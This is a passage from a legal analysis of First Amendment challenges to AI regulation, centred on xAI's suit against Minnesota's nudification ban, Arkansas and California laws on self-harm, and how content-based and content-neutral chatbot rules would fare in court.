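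One of those companies is xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photos. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban is content-based and covers too much harmless speech, such as a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman or a picture made with its subject's consent. It also objects that it would be liable for what users do even though it forbids nudification and enforces that rule.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mainly argues that the ban regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone expresses. It cites *Corley*, the case about software that unlocked DVDs, and compares the ban to the buffer zone in *McCullen*. It adds that the law treats nudified politicians and nudified pop stars alike. It also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because Grok Imagine only carries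 out users' requests, and that xAI can't assert the rights of users whom it bans for making these images.

The state's comparisons to *Corley* and the Massachusetts law seem weak. The software in *Corley* unlocked a DVD whatever film was on it, and people broke the Massachusetts law just by standing in the wrong place. Minnesota's law bans an edit by Grok Imagine only if the finished picture shows certain body parts, so adding a hat to the same photograph is legal. The state also relies on *Ward* to argue that a law's purpose decides whether it is neutral, but since *Reed* courts begin with the text. A court that reaches the question will therefore probably find the ban content-based.

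The exemption for skilled work both helps and weakens the state's case. It lets the state say that people remain free to make a satirical picture by other means. But the state also argues that the injury occurs as soon as the image exists, and a convincing fake made by hand, which the exemption allows, injures its subject just as much.

So far the rulings have rested on other grounds. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after it passed to sue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State." AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* points out that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. In most speech cases, a challenger who is likely to win gets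 the injunction, but the state cited recent Eighth Circuit decisions that require challengers to prove irreparable harm separately. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI had already altered its product for users in the state.

The Justice Department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's nudify ban reaches further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while xAI appeals (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it offers no guidance on content neutrality.

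A narrower content-based law might have been safer. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing intimate images without the subject's consent. The state's brief cites the case as if such images were unprotected, but the court treated them as protected speech and upheld the law under strict scrutiny, as Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) notes. Techdirt calls that opinion a roadmap that the legislature ignored, since the nudification ban doesn't require a lack of consent. The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but opposed the final one.

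Minnesota could easily write a neutral version that forbids AI tools to alter any photo of an identifiable person without that person's consent, whatever the result shows. That would cover nearly every nudified image that now causes harm. It would also stop a satirist from putting the governor in a clown suit and a parent from brightening a photo of the school play. A cap on edits per hour would allow both of those edits, but it would also allow fake nudes up to the limit.

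### Arkansas and California on self-harm

Arkansas tried to describe harmful features by their results. Its Act 901 bars social media platforms from ranking posts or designing their services in ways that could lead someone to suicide, drug purchases, an eating disorder or compulsive use. MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules* reports that the state defended the law as a regulation of conduct. The state attorney general's examples were a different type of "like" button, an algorithm "pushing certain types of content" and notifications sent late at night.

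Judge Timothy Brooks, who suspended the law in late 2025, thought the algorithm example proved the challengers' point. If platforms may push some types of content but not others, he wrote, the law is content-based. He also found the law both too broad and too narrow. Minors could still read or watch material promoting suicide elsewhere, but the law restricted their access to forums where they could discuss it. *Ark. Asks 8th Circ. To Lift Injunction On Social Media Law* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the state asked the Eighth Circuit, the same court that received xAI's appeal, to lift the injunction.

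Arkansas could have written a neutral law that named the button and the late notifications. Instead, it left each company to work out which features cause the listed harms.

California's governor signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety in September 2026. Among other things, they require AI companies to adopt guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*. Such a guardrail can hardly work unless the software recognizes that a conversation is about self-harm. But requiring a safeguard and letting the company design it interferes less with speech than forbidding particular replies, and a court could consider that difference when it chooses which test to apply.

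### One rule in four versions

Suppose a state begins with this rule: "A chatbot must not encourage a user to commit self-harm." The rule is content-based because it depends on what the chatbot says, and viewpoint-based because it forbids encouraging self-harm but allows discouraging it. A court that treats AI output as protected speech would apply strict scrutiny, and *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) suggests the rule might not survive. The defendant had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide, but not merely for encouraging or advising one.

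The content rule fits the harm best. It applies to a dangerous message in the first minute as well as in the third hour, and if companies follow it precisely, it burdens very little harmless use. But a company that fears a lawsuit may block the whole subject, which would turn away people who want to talk about grief or their own recovery.

The state could instead require every operator to write and follow a plan for responding when a user talks about self-harm. The operator might show a crisis line number, end the conversation or alert a member of staff. Every operator must have a plan, but the response depends on the topic of conversation, so the level of scrutiny is hard to predict. A court might treat the duty as an ordinary safety requirement if operators choose their own response, and apply strict scrutiny if the state dictates the words. A plan helps in the dangerous conversations that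 the software recognizes. It places a light burden on harmless users, such as a novelist who is shown a crisis number halfway through writing a scene.

A third version drops any reference to subject matter and gives every user the same reminder after an hour: "You have been using this chatbot for one hour." The reminder is compelled speech, but it states a plain fact about the use of a product, so a court would probably apply *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny. It interrupts every long session for a few seconds but doesn't end any. It might help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change the chatbot's next message, and TikTok's one-hour prompt reduced teenagers' use by only 1.4 percent.

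Finally, the state could end every session after two hours, for both adults and children. The rule still depends only on elapsed time, and because it restricts speech without compelling any, a court would apply ordinary intermediate scrutiny. The cap affects only danger that is still present after two hours. It also cuts off harmless language lessons, programming sessions and games that run longer than that.

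Invented numbers make the cost of this last version easier to see. Imagine a service with 1,000,000 sessions a week, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The cap cuts short 50,000 sessions, including 400 of the dangerous ones. It reaches 40 percent of the danger, and the number of harmless sessions it burdens for each dangerous one is

(50,000 − 400) / 400 = 124.

Length is a useful clue in this example. Of the sessions that pass two hours, 0.8 percent are dangerous, eight times the rate among all sessions (0.1 percent). But because danger is rare, the cap still interrupts about 124 harmless sessions for each dangerous one. Rarity also causes errors in a filter that looks for dangerous messages. If the filter recognized 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly interrupted 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would stop 900 dangerous sessions and 9,990 harmless ones. That is about eleven harmless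 sessions for each dangerous one, far fewer than under the cap.

The cap looks worse if cutting a session short doesn't always prevent harm. Some users will have read the dangerous message in the first hour, and others will open a different app. If the cap made only 100 of those 400 sessions safer, it would cut short 496 harmless sessions for each one it improved.

A challenger would argue that a cap with these results burdens substantially more speech than necessary, and would point to the response plan as a narrower tool. The state could answer that a court might strike down the plan as content-based. It is unclear whether a judge would accept the constitutional risk of a precise rule as a reason to use a blunt one.

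These figures count a session as dangerous because of what the chatbot wrote, so a state that relied on them would be justifying the cap by content. If the state instead defended the cap as a way to protect sleep, it would need evidence about sleep, and the 40 percent figure would not help.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Wright (2020) argues in *Time, Place, and Manner Restrictions on Speech* that the difference between a ban and a time, place and manner rule is arbitrary, because one can reasonably describe either as the other. The two-hour cap is also an absolute ban on the third hour of a conversation. Minnesota does the reverse and describes a ban as a manner rule when it says that people may still depict a shirtless politician as long as they don't use an automatic tool. Wright would drop the distinction and have courts focus less on tailoring and more on whether the remaining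 channels leave speakers meaningfully worse off by their own standards.

Wright is correct that a rule isn't mild just because it mentions time or manner. But his argument doesn't change which rules are content-based and which are neutral. The cap is still neutral, however one describes it, because it ends the conversation whatever the subject. Minnesota's law is still content-based because it depends on which body parts a picture shows, even if the state calls it a rule about tools.

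The argument matters more when a court asks whether a neutral rule leaves people adequate alternatives, because the answer depends on how the court describes the loss. If the loss is one conversation with a chatbot, the user can have another tomorrow. But tomorrow's conversation is a poor substitute if the person has lost company at two in the morning. Wright's own test might favor the cap more than current law does, since the 124 harmless sessions would count for less and most of the people in them could continue the next day.

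A more practical objection is that neutral rules restrict more speech than targeted ones. *Free Speech Doctrine After Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, a 2016 note in the Harvard Law Review, says that *Reed* forces legislatures "to regulate all speech in order to regulate any speech." The note gives the example of laws against begging. After *Reed*, courts struck down several ordinances against asking for money because they singled out one kind of request. Some cities then wrote broader ordinances to satisfy the new standard, but challengers began to win against those too, so the cities gave up precision without gaining much legal safety.

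Broad rules do have a political advantage. Justice Jackson argued in a 1949 case about advertising on trucks that officials who must impose a rule on everyone can't escape voters' anger by picking on a few. A two-hour cap for all users would annoy programmers, novelists and language students, and a legislature expecting their complaints would choose the limit carefully. This protection is much weaker for the many limits that cover only minors, who can't vote.

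The extra burden also depends on how much of a tool's use is harmful. According to testimony quoted in the state's brief, one AI editing tool produced roughly 3 million sexualized images in its first 11 days on a social network, about 65 percent of its output. A neutral order to switch off the tool would have stopped about one other image for every two sexualized ones. Many sexualized images are not nudified, and some subjects may have consented, so the ratio of harmless to harmful images would be higher than that, but probably still far below 124 to 1. A legislature should therefore look for a single feature that accounts for most of the harm before it caps the use of a whole service.

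Neutral wording can also hide hostility to certain speech. The Harvard note reports that many scholars see the content test mainly as a way to detect laws motivated by such hostility. A legislature that resented a protest movement could find out how many automated messages the movement's members send and set a cap just below that number. Courts have sometimes been reluctant to examine lawmakers' motives. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. Congress had banned the destruction of draft cards the year before he burned his, and some members had made clear they were angry at protesters. The Court found a neutral administrative reason for the ban and declined to strike it down over what a few legislators had said.

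Challengers can now argue that lawmakers' hostility to a message makes a neutral-looking law content-based, but they still have to prove that motive. The details of a rule are often better evidence of it than lawmakers' speeches. If a cap on messages is meant to protect people's inboxes, there is no reason for it to begin six weeks before an election or to exempt messages from elected officials.

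A state can fail this test without any bad intent. If legislators debate a ban on encouraging self-harm and then replace it with a two-hour cap, the record will contain many statements about dangerous messages. To rely on *TikTok*, the state would have to find a sufficient neutral reason in the same record.

### Dealing with the content directly

Instead of replacing a broad content-based ban with a neutral rule, a state can narrow the ban to speech the First Amendment doesn't protect. Minnesota's brief mentions obscenity and sexual images of children as examples, but it overstates the second category. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that involved no real child. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects altered photographs of real children, but it noted that these harm an actual person. A ban on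 nudifying children's photographs would therefore be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than the law Minnesota passed.

Fraud and defamation are also unprotected, although both depend partly on someone's state of mind. Fraud law works well against a criminal who imitates a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, because he knows he is lying and wants the money. It works less well when nobody intended the falsehood. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and the judge found no proof that OpenAI had been careless. Defamation law also covers only false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation, and the election deepfake law in *Kohls v. Bonta* reached well beyond that. Encouraging self-harm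 usually fits neither category. The exception for speech integral to crime may not apply either, since suicide is generally not a crime.

Lawsuits after the event let a court examine one conversation or image instead of restricting millions. Five children have brought a class action against xAI over sexual images of them, two Arkansas families have sued over images of their daughters, and a British legislator has sued over images of herself. According to the state's brief, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. A sum like that gives a company a reason to improve its safeguards. These suits still raise some First Amendment problems, because damages for what a chatbot wrote can punish content just as a fine does.

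The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act adds a faster remedy. Since May 19, 2026, covered platforms have had to provide a way for people to report intimate images published without their consent and have them removed (MultiState, *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*). The state argues in its brief that such remedies come too late. Someone has to find the image first, and it may be on a site that ignores removal requests. Criminal penalties work only if the police can identify and reach the culprit, and more than half of victims don't know who made the images. This is a good argument for acting earlier, but it doesn't justify a ban that also covers images whose subjects consented.

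Companies can act earlier without meeting any constitutional test, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private firms. A chatbot company can forbid its model from encouraging self-harm, run a filter on every conversation and accept eleven mistakes for each success. If the filter turns away people who need help, the company can correct it within days.

Voluntary rules depend on the company's competence and its willingness to enforce them. xAI forbids nudification and told the appeals court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against it, according to MPR News. In its complaint, xAI also said it had suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026 and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Those figures show that xAI enforces its rules against many users, but also that its safeguards had not stopped those users from trying.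 A competitor may have no such rules, and a company that has them can drop them.

Officials can urge companies to change their practices, but they can't use threats to impose rules they could not enact. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator would violate the First Amendment by coercing insurers to cut ties with a gun-rights group because of its advocacy. A governor may publicly ask chatbot companies to stop their models from encouraging self-harm, but threatening to investigate the companies that refuse would invite the same kind of lawsuit.
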